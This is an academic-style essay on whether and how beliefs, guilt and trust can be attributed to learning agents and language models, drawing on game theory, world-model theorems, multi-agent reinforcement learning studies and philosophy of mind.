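Belief-dependent utility makes it even harder to infer beliefs from a policy. To avoid trivial explanations, we required an outcome to have the same value whatever the agent had observed. A guilt-averse trustee breaks this rule, since a message from the truster can change how he feels about grabbing without changing how much money he gets. We have to weaken the rule so that observations can affect an outcome's value, but only by changing the agent's beliefs. But we don't know how each message changes his beliefs, which is what we hoped to learn from his choices.

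Suppose a trustee's policy is to share if the truster has sent the message "I expect you to share" and to grab if she hasn't. There are at least three explanations:

- He is guilt-averse. With a sensitivity of 0.5, he shares only if he thinks she gave sharing a probability above 0.8, and the message raises his estimate *q* from 0.6 to 0.9.
- He follows a rule to share whenever he sees that sentence, and has no estimate of what she expects.
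- He wants only money, but has learned that people who send the message tend to reward sharing in later rounds.

The message changes three things at once, namely what he thinks she expects, the words in front of him and his prospects of a later reward. To tell the explanations apart, we have to change these separately. For example, we could show him the truster's forecast, as Ellingsen and his co-authors did, or we could tell him that this is the last round and that she will never learn what he did. If he believes what we tell him, the three trustees should behave as follows:

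| What the trustee observes | Guilt | Rule | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, more rounds to come | shares | shares | shares |
| No message, more rounds to come | grabs | grabs | grabs |
| Message, but her forecast was only 0.5, more rounds to come | grabs | shares | shares |
| No message, but her forecast was 0.9, more rounds to come | shares | grabs | grabs |
| Message, last round, she will never find out | shares | shares | grabs |

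Showing him her forecast separates guilt from the rule. Removing the future separates the rule from the hope of reward, and either change separates guilt from the hope of reward. (This assumes that people who send the message reward sharing whatever their forecast was. If the reward depends on the forecast, only removing the future will do.)

The forecasts also help us measure his sensitivity to guilt, which choices alone can't separate from his estimate. If we show him a range of forecasts and he starts sharing at 0.8, his sensitivity is 0.5. This again assumes that he believes the forecasts and that only money and guilt affect his choice.

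Each of these tests eliminates a simple rule, but a more complex rule could list every possible observation and prescribe sharing exactly when a guilt-averse trustee would share. That rule would produce the same policy as the trustee's. Since we know the whole policy, observing more of his behaviour cannot distinguish the two.

### World models in the policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to think that policies reveal more than this. It proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment, whatever the agent's internal design or training. The proof assumes that the agent is competent, which we can check from outside, but not that it is rational in Savage's sense.

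Their agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible policy. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that the agent's policy is deterministic.

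To extract a probability, they give the agent either-or goals and look at its first action. Suppose the agent repeatedly plays the truster with a partner who shares with a fixed probability of 0.6. Its goal is either to press a left button and then see its partner share at most *k* times in ten rounds of trusting, or to press a right button and then see its partner share more than *k* times.

| *k* | At most *k* shares | More than *k* shares | Best first action |
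|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | right |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | right |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | left |

The best policy switches from right to left at *k* = 6, which suggests a probability of about 6/10. With a partner who shared 30 per cent of the time, it would switch at 3. An agent that couldn't tell these partners apart would often press the wrong button and fail the competence requirement. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an extracted probability *P* is at most

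√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

With *P* = 0.6 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.02 for goals of depth 1,001.

This avoids the problem of the two bettors because we choose the goal and can measure how often the agent achieves it. If the agent cared more about success when its partner was a sharer, it would sometimes press the wrong button, which would lower its success rate. The method also worked when the assumptions weren't fully met. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

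The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal. The theorem also doesn't cover the reinforcement-learning truster from the first section, which had one decision to make and one reward to pursue.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents are competent only in parts of their environment. They test each transition separately and certify those where the agent performs well. At a depth of 100, their error bound is 0.67 per cent, whereas that of Richens and colleagues would be 5.31 per cent. In a maze with 625 states, an agent could fetch a key and open a door at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and paper from uncertified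 ones.

The certification needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference. Lu and colleagues prove that such an outside check is necessary. If an agent fails at a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same policy would have succeeded. If a truster keeps trusting a partner who always grabs, the policy alone doesn't show whether the truster believes that the partner usually shares, or knows that he grabs and plans badly.

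The theorem lets us infer from an agent's success that its policy contains the truth, so we can't use it to find a false belief. This is an important difference from belief in game theory. Richens and colleagues note that their algorithm would recover the agent's own model, true or false, if we assumed that the agent did nearly as well as possible by that model's standards. But that assumes the agent has a model, and whether a trained agent has one is part of the question.

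Richens and colleagues use "contain" to mean only that we can calculate the transition probabilities from the policy. Their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses these probabilities to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, which doesn't establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. Similarly, an observer could calculate a forecast from the running scores kept by the learner in the last section, although the learner never made that forecast.

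### From transitions to minds

If we accept the extracted 0.6 as a belief, it is a first-order belief about what the partner will do. To the agent, however, the partner is a part of the environment that returns money 60 per cent of the time. A partner who returns money out of guilt in 60 per cent of rounds has the same transition probabilities as one who decides at the same rate by rolling a die, and these probabilities contain no information about what the partner expects.

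Real partners also learn, which breaks the assumption that the probabilities never change. We could restore it by including the whole history of play in the state, but the model would then have to predict the partner's move after every possible history. *MetaMind* (2026) argues that standard world models fail with several agents for a similar reason, and that reliable prediction requires inferring the others' hidden goals and beliefs. That may be the most practical way to predict them, but it isn't the only possible one. An agent that always meets the same partners can use a much smaller model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives an example where a complete model of the environment is infinite, but a model of what can happen when this particular agent acts in it is finite. The paper leaves the extension to other agents, and to the beliefs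 we can attribute to an AI system, for future work. Lu and colleagues also leave the case of several agents for later, and they have in mind agents that pool their knowledge of the environment.

The most useful extension here may be one about hidden states, since another player's beliefs are hidden. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that the theorem still holds if the agent acts partly at random and can't fully observe its environment, provided that *δ* is below one half. This is true even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. An agent can achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has done so, but it can choose well between two goals only if its policy reflects the hidden probabilities. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only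 to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

The same should apply to beliefs. If an agent's goals concern only moves and money, its success doesn't guarantee that its policy contains anything about its partner's beliefs. To get that guarantee, we would have to give the agent goals about those beliefs, such as "press left if she gives sharing a probability of at most 0.5, and right if she gives it more", and check its answers against what she actually believed. If the agent did well across many histories and messages, we could work out from its policy how evidence changes her expectations.

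Good play is a weaker test. *ToM2Vec* (2026) describes agents that play better with partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but acknowledges that some of the improvement might come from learning information that correlates with the partner's actions, without any theory of the partner. The researchers therefore also asked the agents multiple-choice questions about the partner's beliefs, desires and actions, with 300 examples of each, though correct answers wouldn't show that an agent acts on them.

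## What do builders of learning agents mean by belief, guilt and trust?

An outside observer may know only an agent's policy, but its builders also know how it works. When they write that it has beliefs or feels guilty, we can look in the program for what they mean. In some programs, a belief is a set of numbers that the agent reads before each move. In others, the numbers exist only during training and help set the reward. Often there are no such numbers, and "guilt" or "trust" names a pattern of behaviour.

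To tell these uses apart, we should ask whether the agent has an estimate of what the other player expects, and whether changing that estimate would change the agent's next move. Changing only the other player's actual expectation would not distinguish them. If the agent sees no sign of the change, it will act as before, but so would a guilt-averse person, who would act differently only if her own estimate changed.

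### Beliefs that the agent consults

Engineers often model an agent that can't see everything as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and uses them to choose its action. An ordinary POMDP treats other agents as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends it to interactive POMDPs, in which the agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a state of the world and a model of the other agent. The model can be as simple as a fixed frequency for each action, which is how a fictitious player models its opponent. It can also be a type in Harsanyi's sense, with beliefs and preferences.

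After the agent acts and observes *o*, its new probability for state *s*′ and model *m*′ is proportional to the sum of

*b*(*s*, *m*) × P(*a* | *m*) × P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × P(*m*′ | *m*, *a*, *s*′)

over all previous states *s*, previous models *m* and actions *a* that the other agent might have taken. Here *b* is the old belief, and the agent's own action is left out because the agent knows it. The last factor is the probability that the other agent observed something that changed its beliefs from those in *m* to those in *m*′.

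Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears the tiger growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. It may also hear a door creak if the other agent opens one.

Let agent A give each door a probability of 0.5 and be certain that agent B does the same. Opening a door would be worth −45 to B, so A predicts that B will listen. B will then give the left door a probability of either 0.85 or 0.15, depending on which growl it hears. A can't observe which, but it can calculate the probability of each combination:

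| Tiger's position | B's probability for the left door | A's prediction | After A hears a growl on the left and no creak |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

A now assigns a probability of 0.85 to the left door, which is a first-order belief. A also assigns a probability of 0.745 to B having heard the growl on the left, which is a second-order belief because it concerns what B now thinks.

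A needs this second-order belief because if B opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again, and the growls A has heard no longer help A locate it. In a three-move version, A starts with no idea what B believes. After one growl on the left, with two moves to go, A expects B to listen with probability 0.966. An agent that treated B as noise would keep using a probability of 0.8, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that it would get a lower average reward.

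If we changed A's memory to make A nearly certain that B knew where the tiger was, but left its history of growls and creaks the same, A would predict B's next move differently, and its own best action could change. A therefore acts on an estimate of what B believes, though in this game B's beliefs matter only because they help A predict B's moves. The general definition also lets the reward depend on the model of the other agent as well as on the state of the world, although Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that usually only the state will matter. An agent that fits this definition could therefore have the guilt-averse trustee's utility.

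The main drawback is the amount of computation. If A's model of B contains a model of A, which contains a model of B, and so on, A can only approximate the update. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore also define agents whose models stop at a fixed depth. With *M* models at each of *l* levels, such an agent has to solve on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs and may still fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply.

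Poker programs have used explicit beliefs too. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes ReBeL, which beat a top professional at two-player Texas hold'em. The paper explains ReBeL's beliefs with a simpler game in which each player holds one of 52 cards. The program keeps 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, and updates them after every bet. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak card, and the program assumes that the opponent raises with 90 per cent of strong cards and 30 per cent of weak ones. After a raise, the probability of a strong card is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the program had assumed that the opponent raised equally often with both, the probability would have stayed at 0.5, so the same history can lead to different beliefs and different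 play.

Half of the 104 probabilities are those the opponent should assign to the program's own card, so they estimate what the opponent believes. But ReBeL can calculate them only by assuming that both players know each other's policies, so it can't account for an opponent who misreads the program's bets. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the program doesn't have access to a human opponent's policy.

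In the board game Stratego, each player has 40 hidden pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to list. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a separate "belief network" to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, their program, Ataraxos, draws possible arrangements from this network, plays out candidate moves under each and uses the results to adjust its choice. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

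The belief network gives Ataraxos first-order beliefs about hidden facts, and changing its output would change the program's moves. But Sokota and colleagues trained the network on games Ataraxos had played against itself, so it estimates which pieces a copy of Ataraxos would have in the opponent's position. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and whatever habits he showed over the 20 games had no effect on its beliefs. The design also includes no explicit estimate of what Niemeijer believed about the program's pieces, so evidently a program can play better than any human without one.

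### Beliefs in the training reward

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, used beliefs differently. Their agents play a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. In one version, each hunter gets 40 if both hunt stag and 20 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts hare, that hunter gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria.

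Each agent keeps two numbers. The first is the probability *p* that its partner will hunt stag. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "zero-order" belief, but it is a first-order belief in the terms used so far. The second is the agent's estimate *q* of the probability its partner gives to the agent hunting stag. They call this a "first-order" belief, but here it counts as a second-order belief, reduced to a single number.

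After each game, the agent uses *q* to predict what a selfish partner would have done. Its confidence level *c*, between 0 and 1, rises if the prediction matches what the partner did and falls if it doesn't. The agent then moves *p* towards its prediction and *q* towards its own latest choice, each by the fraction *c* of the remaining distance. For example, if *q* is 0.6, *c* is 0.5 and the agent has just hunted stag, *q* rises to 0.8, because the agent assumes that its partner noticed.

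The agent next calculates the payoff *φ* that it thinks its partner expected:

*φ* = 40*pq* + 30(1 − *p*)*q* + 0 × *p*(1 − *q*) + 20(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Its training reward follows the economists' formula for guilt:

own payoff − *θ* × (*φ* − partner's payoff)

As before, the bracket counts as zero if the partner did at least as well as expected. With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.8, *φ* is 30.8, and the rewards are:

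| Agent hunts | Partner hunts | Payoffs: agent / partner | Partner's shortfall | Reward if *θ* = 1 | Reward if *θ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stag | stag | 40 / 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| hare | stag | 30 / 0 | 30.8 | −0.8 | −62.4 |
| stag | hare | 0 / 30 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| hare | hare | 20 / 20 | 10.8 | 9.2 | −12.4 |

If *θ* is 1, the agent still prefers hare when its partner hunts hare. If *θ* is 3, it prefers stag whatever its partner does, because joining the partner at the hares would cut the partner's payoff from 30 to 20. In general, let *m* be the payoff from hunting hare together, *c* the payoff from hunting hare alone (not the confidence level), and *g* the payoff from hunting stag alone. Nguyen and colleagues prove that hunting stag together is the only pure equilibrium if, for both agents, *φ* is above *m* and

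*θ* > (*m* − *g*) / (min(*φ*, *c*) − *m*)

Here the threshold is 20 / (30 − 20) = 2. But if *p* and *q* are both 0.2, *φ* is only 19.2. Hunting hare together then disappoints nobody, so no value of *θ* is high enough. Nguyen and colleagues note that in such cases expectations must first rise during training.

Their proof treats *φ* as fixed while the agents consider what to do. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), which is about checking psychological games by computer, uses a stricter notion of equilibrium from psychological game theory, in which the players' beliefs must match their strategies. If both agents hunt hare and both expect this, then *φ* is 20 and neither incurs a guilt penalty, so this is still an equilibrium in the stricter sense, however large *θ* is. The guilt penalty affects the agents while they are learning, when what they expect and what they do can differ.

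Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the second-order belief mattered by training other agents that had the same guilt penalty but never updated *q*. In the game above, with *θ* set to 200, the agents that updated *q* were more likely to be cooperating after 500 steps, especially if they had started with a low probability of hunting stag. The researchers also ran a version on a small grid, where the agents had to walk to their prey. There, the agents that updated *q* learned to cooperate sooner than the others if they started near the hares, but did about as well as the others if they started near the stag.

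This is good evidence that updating *q* makes a better training reward, but weaker evidence that the agents use second-order beliefs to cooperate. Since *q* is a running average of the agent's own past choices, we could describe the penalty without mentioning beliefs, as one that tends to grow the more often the agent has cooperated.

On the grid, the trained network doesn't consult *p* or *q* at all. Nguyen and colleagues define its policy as a function of the state of the game, and the two numbers affect only the reward the agent receives after each episode. If we deleted them after training, the agent would make the same moves. If we set *q* to zero during training, the reward would change and the policy might gradually change with it, but the next move would not. (If training continued without the guilt penalty, the agent might well go back to hunting hare.)

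The network could have developed its own estimate, for instance by learning that a partner who walks towards the hares isn't counting on help. But the training method doesn't guarantee this, and a network that had simply learned to approach the stag would have earned the same reward in most episodes.

*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) goes further and removes belief even from the training reward. It trains agents to choose between a safe payoff and a lottery on behalf of themselves and a partner. The agent receives a guilt penalty when the partner gets less than the lottery's average payoff, whatever the partner expected. If the lottery gives 20 or 0 with equal probability and the partner gets 0, the shortfall is 10, even if somebody had convinced the partner that the lottery was rigged. The network's only inputs are the three possible payoffs and whether it is its turn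 to decide.

Mehta and Shah estimated the weight of the penalty from an experiment in which 40 people rated their happiness after such choices. With the estimated weight of 1.118, agents chose the safe option 45.9 per cent of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4 per cent. They chose it 39.8 per cent of the time with a weight of 1, and 10.1 per cent with no penalty. But the estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the human data are compatible with a much larger weight or no penalty. The close match could easily be luck, especially as Mehta and Shah trained with only one random seed per weight.

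### Mental words for patterns of behaviour

Some researchers use "guilt" for a penalty that follows a bad action. In a 2017 model by Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and colleagues, each agent counts its own wrongdoings and punishes itself by giving up some of its payoff when the count reaches a threshold. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, extended this model to populations whose members imitate successful neighbours. They compared agents that feel guilty after any defection with "social" agents that feel guilty only if their partner also feels guilty.

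Suppose that a game lasts ten rounds, cooperating in a round lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, and feeling guilty lowers the agent's payoff by 1. An agent with non-social guilt defects once, feels guilty and then cooperates. Against a partner that always defects, it ends with −10 and the partner with 18. An agent with social guilt observes that this partner feels no guilt, so it keeps defecting and ends with 0. Two agents with social guilt defect once, feel guilty and then cooperate for nine rounds. Each ends with 8 if observing the other's guilt doesn't lower its payoff.

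Cimpeanu and colleagues found that when everybody can meet everybody, only social guilt can spread, and only if the fee for observing others' guilt is low. When agents meet only their neighbours, those with non-social guilt can survive in clusters. Cimpeanu and colleagues say social guilt requires an effort to understand other agents' internal states, but their model represents this only as the fee and a rule that depends on the partner's strategy. The penalty for defecting is the same whether the partner expected cooperation or defection. The agent has no estimate of what its partner expected that we could alter.

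The word "reciprocity" has changed in a similar way. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained selfish agents alongside "imitators". An imitator's reward is reduced by the square of the difference between its own niceness and the selfish agent's. An action's niceness is how much it raises the other player's expected future reward from its level before the action.

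In one of their games, collecting any coin earns 1, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. Imitators learned to measure niceness fairly well, giving an average of −0.35 to taking a coin of the other player's colour and almost zero to taking one of their own. In another game, five players had to clean a river so that apples would grow. A selfish agent learned to help clean when the other four were imitators, because they cleaned less when it cleaned less. When the researchers kept training copies of this agent without the imitators, the copies soon cleaned less.

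Niceness resembles kindness in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, but it leaves out what the other player intended. Suppose half of all trusters trust, and the trustee always shares. Being trusted then raises his expected payoff from 7.5 to 10, so trusting him has a niceness of 2.5, whatever the truster expected him to do. Its kindness, however, is 2.5 if she was sure he would share and 4.5 if she was sure he would grab. (The imitators couldn't play the trust game, because the method requires both players to have the same options and payoffs.) Like Nguyen and colleagues' *p* and *q*, niceness affects only the training reward, so a trained imitator doesn't use it.

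In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) use "intention" to mean a rule that turns the history of play into an action. They trained a classifier to recognise four such rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move, and repeat a move that worked but change one that didn't (win-stay lose-shift). The classifier was right about 94 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of moves were altered at random. They then applied it to language models, most of them released in 2024. Win-stay lose-shift accounted for 46.5 per cent of the labels for Llama 3.1 405B and 34.1 per cent for GPT-4o.

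By this definition, an agent's intention can't depend on the partner's expectation unless the expectation shows in the history. Ten rounds may also be too few to identify the agent's rule. If both players cooperate throughout, always cooperating, copying and win-stay lose-shift all produce the same ten moves. Huynh and colleagues therefore give such games several labels. In their abstract they promise to capture the "underlying intentions" that guide the models' decisions, but they also write that the models' behaviour "does not reflect genuine intentions".

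Finally, builders often use "trust" to mean an amount of money. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models play the $10 trust game that Kumar and colleagues later adapted. In the role of one of 53 invented people, a model wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing how much to send. Xie and colleagues counted a model as showing trust if it sent a positive amount it could afford and its written reasoning explained the amount.

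They also ran a version in which the other player could return nothing, so that no belief about repayment could justify sending money:

| | Return possible | No return possible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from an earlier study | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 |

GPT-4 sent more money than people did, so by the usual measure it was more trusting. But only about 9 per cent of what it sent, or 60 cents, depended on the possibility of a return, compared with 40 per cent for people. Xie and colleagues take the 60 cents as a sign that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity. That may be right, but generosity, or imitation of generous people in its training data, would account for most of what it sent.

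*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to why it acts as it does. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in 36 versions of the game, models mostly sent nothing, everything or a simple fraction of their budget, which suggests that the amounts are at best a coarse measure of what the models expect.

Unlike the agents with evolved guilt, a language model could have an estimate of what its partner will return, and changing that estimate might change how much it sends. But the amount sent doesn't show whether the model has such an estimate, so newer studies measure expectations separately. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the copies of Qwen3-32B that expected more money back and sent more also gave more, on average, to users of AI when they could get nothing back. Expected returns may therefore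 not explain all of the difference in how much the copies sent.

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* describes a way to measure what a model expects before it has any evidence. The researchers showed a model five past exchanges and asked what fraction of the money the next trustee would return. They used its answer to generate five new exchanges, showed it those and repeated this 30 times. By then the answers no longer depended on the starting point, and the researchers treated the distribution of answers as the model's prior.

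They then had GPT-4.1 play the trustee and used this prior to predict how much it would return. The predictions correlated with its choices at 0.82, about as well as predictions based on data from human players. But here an expectation about trustees in general predicts the model's own behavior as trustee. As with the false consensus effect in people, the expectation might come from the model's own inclination to share.

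### What the proxies are good for

Following common usage, we call a pattern of action or a term in a training reward a behavioural proxy when it is named after a mental state. A proxy can be useful even if the agent has no such state. If a model usually repeats moves that worked, we can predict its next move without knowing what it believes. An engineer who only needs agents to keep a shared river clean can reward them for matching each other's niceness. It may even help that the agents don't have to guess what anyone expects, since guessing takes computation and can go wrong.

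Mental words mislead people who use them to predict what an agent will do in new situations. A stag-hunt agent described as guilt-averse can't respond when its partner announces that it isn't counting on any help, because the trained network has no input for announcements. Someone relying on the description might expect the agent to feel free to hunt hare. Eccles and colleagues' imitators respond to the effects of an action, so they treat a coin taken by mistake the same as one taken on purpose, though you might expect an agent that reciprocates to overlook an accident. GPT-4 sent $6.3 of its $10 to a partner who couldn't send any back, though you might expect an agent that trusts its partner to stop sending money in that case.

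## What must a state do to count as a belief?

To say that an agent has only a proxy for a belief, we need some idea of what a real belief would be. On the mental reading, a belief is something in the player that represents what others will do and helps cause the player's move. Philosophers of mind have more detailed accounts, and they disagree about whether a belief requires anything inside the player. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main accounts and ask what each implies for artificial systems.

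### Three theories of belief

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that stands for it and plays the right role in thought and action. In Jerry Fodor's version, the state must be something that can be true or false, it must have causal powers, and everyday generalisations about beliefs must be largely true of it. One such generalisation is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

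Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these conditions to the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant combines a language model with a text file that records its observations, goals and plans. The program feeds important entries to the model, which writes a plan for the next day. One inhabitant, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everybody in town and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that this inhabitant has beliefs in Fodor's sense, because the sentences in its file can be true or false and shape what it does in ways that make sense.

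Most trained policies have no explicit store of beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues' stag-hunt agents kept their two belief numbers outside the network, so a representationalist would have to look inside the network for any representations that training had produced.

A common objection to representationalism is that people believe far more than they could have stored. The truster believes that the trustee has fewer than a thousand fingers, though she has never thought about it. Representationalists can reply that she also believes, in a weaker sense, whatever follows easily from what she has stored. For a trained agent, what follows easily must be something the agent itself can work out and act on. In the Green and Red game, we could calculate a forecast from the running scores, but the learner that kept those scores couldn't use that forecast when the payoffs changed.

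Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe that the trustee will share is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if he did share and your other beliefs were true. What produces the dispositions doesn't matter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that by this standard even a simple reinforcement-learning agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals.

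The difficulty is that Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants. A dispositionalist can reply that we attribute beliefs and desires together, and that most combinations won't fit a wide enough pattern of behaviour. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, therefore recommends studying whole classes of situations, because nobody can interpret a one-off case. A single decision to trust would be such a case. But Savage's two bettors made the same choices among all possible acts, so even a complete pattern can fit several combinations of belief and desire. The dispositionalist may then have to say that there is no further fact about which belief the bettor has.

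Eric Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to think and feel. Somebody who believes that the trustee will share is disposed to trust him, to infer that she will go home with 10, and to feel surprised if he grabs. On his view, an agent with the right behaviour and inferences but no conscious experience would be a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would know only that the aliens were at least borderline believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also say they know of no argument from him that feelings explain anything here that dispositions to draw inferences don't, and it's less clear how he could answer that.

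Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that an agent has certain beliefs if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent with those beliefs and suitable desires. Dennett says that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This view is close to the as-if reading, but interpretationists also count what a person says as evidence and think the person really has the beliefs.

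Dennett requires belief talk to explain the behaviour *better* than treating the system as a physical object or an artefact would. This is his reply to the objection that a thermostat would count as believing that the room is cold and wanting to warm it. The thermostat fails the test because a strip of metal that bends with the temperature explains everything it does. A network with billions of weights might pass only because nobody can yet explain it any other way, and it would be odd if it stopped having beliefs when researchers understood its weights. An interpretationist can reply that the pattern in its behaviour would still be there, and that somebody who knew every weight but missed the pattern would have missed something real.

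### Four conditions for an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions for calling a state inside a language model a belief. They grant that many theories of belief don't require an internal state, but they look for one because researchers can read and change every number in the network, while the usual ways of measuring beliefs work badly on models. For example, an experimenter can promise to pay a model by a proper scoring rule, but the model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

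Suppose they train a probe, a small model that predicts a fact from another network's internal activity. From the activity of a network playing the truster, the probe reads off a number between 0 and 1, which may be the network's probability that its partner will share. Herrmann and Levinstein would assess it as follows, with each condition a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** The number should score well on questions where we would expect the network to know the answer, such as whether a partner with a long record of sharing will share again.
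- **Coherence.** If the number for "he will share" is 0.6, the number for "he will not share" should be 0.4. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the number alone, and the method should also work on combinations such as "he will share and it will rain".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the activity should work for other subjects, such as cities or arithmetic.
- **Use.** The network should use the state as one would use a belief in working out what to do, so changing the state should change the output.

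Herrmann and Levinstein require a network's beliefs to be accurate only where it ought to know the answer, so it can still have false beliefs, as people do. Davidson similarly thought an interpreter must start by assuming that a stranger is right about most obvious things. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but it's much harder to say which falsehoods a model could reasonably believe after training on most of the internet.

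A state can meet one condition and fail another. The network might keep an accurate record of its partner's generosity that no later computation uses, so the record meets the accuracy condition but fails the use condition. Or the word "promise" might activate a state that makes the network trust its partner, even when the message is "I promise nothing". That state affects the output but fails the coherence condition. An early probe for true statements failed in a similar way when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", and its accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

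Accuracy and coherence together are not enough to make a state a belief. A state that tracks "most Westerners believe this" could match one that tracks "this is true" on every sentence in a test set, because researchers can test only sentences whose truth is settled. Uniformity and use help narrow the possibilities.

Use is hard to test because the effect of a belief depends on what the agent wants. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. Similarly, changing a trustee's estimate of what the truster expected would affect guilt-averse and reciprocal trustees in opposite ways, and wouldn't affect one who wanted only money. To detect that last trustee's belief, we would have to give him a decision in which it mattered, such as a paid guess at what the truster expected.

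### Changing what an action achieves

Psychologists who study animals have faced the same problem, but could not read their subjects' states as easily. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a test they proposed in 1990. They attribute a belief and a desire to an animal only if its action depends on both a belief about the action's result and a desire for that result. An experimenter can test this by changing the link between the action and the result, or how much the animal wants the result, and seeing whether the action changes to match.

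Their example is a pigeon that pecks at a small visual signal because the signal has always come before food. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks. A pigeon that wanted food and believed that pecking prevented it would stop pecking. The pigeon does stop after a while, because the signal no longer predicts food. But once it stops, food follows the signal again, and the pigeon goes back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

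Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that an animal in such an experiment may get food often enough to keep believing that its action works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't fit the cycle, because the pigeon starts pecking again just after *not* pecking has succeeded.

They accept that an animal can fail the test for other reasons. For example, when rats that work for sugar solution are thirsty instead of hungry, they change how they work only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this could see no change and wrongly conclude that the rats' behaviour had nothing to do with what they wanted.

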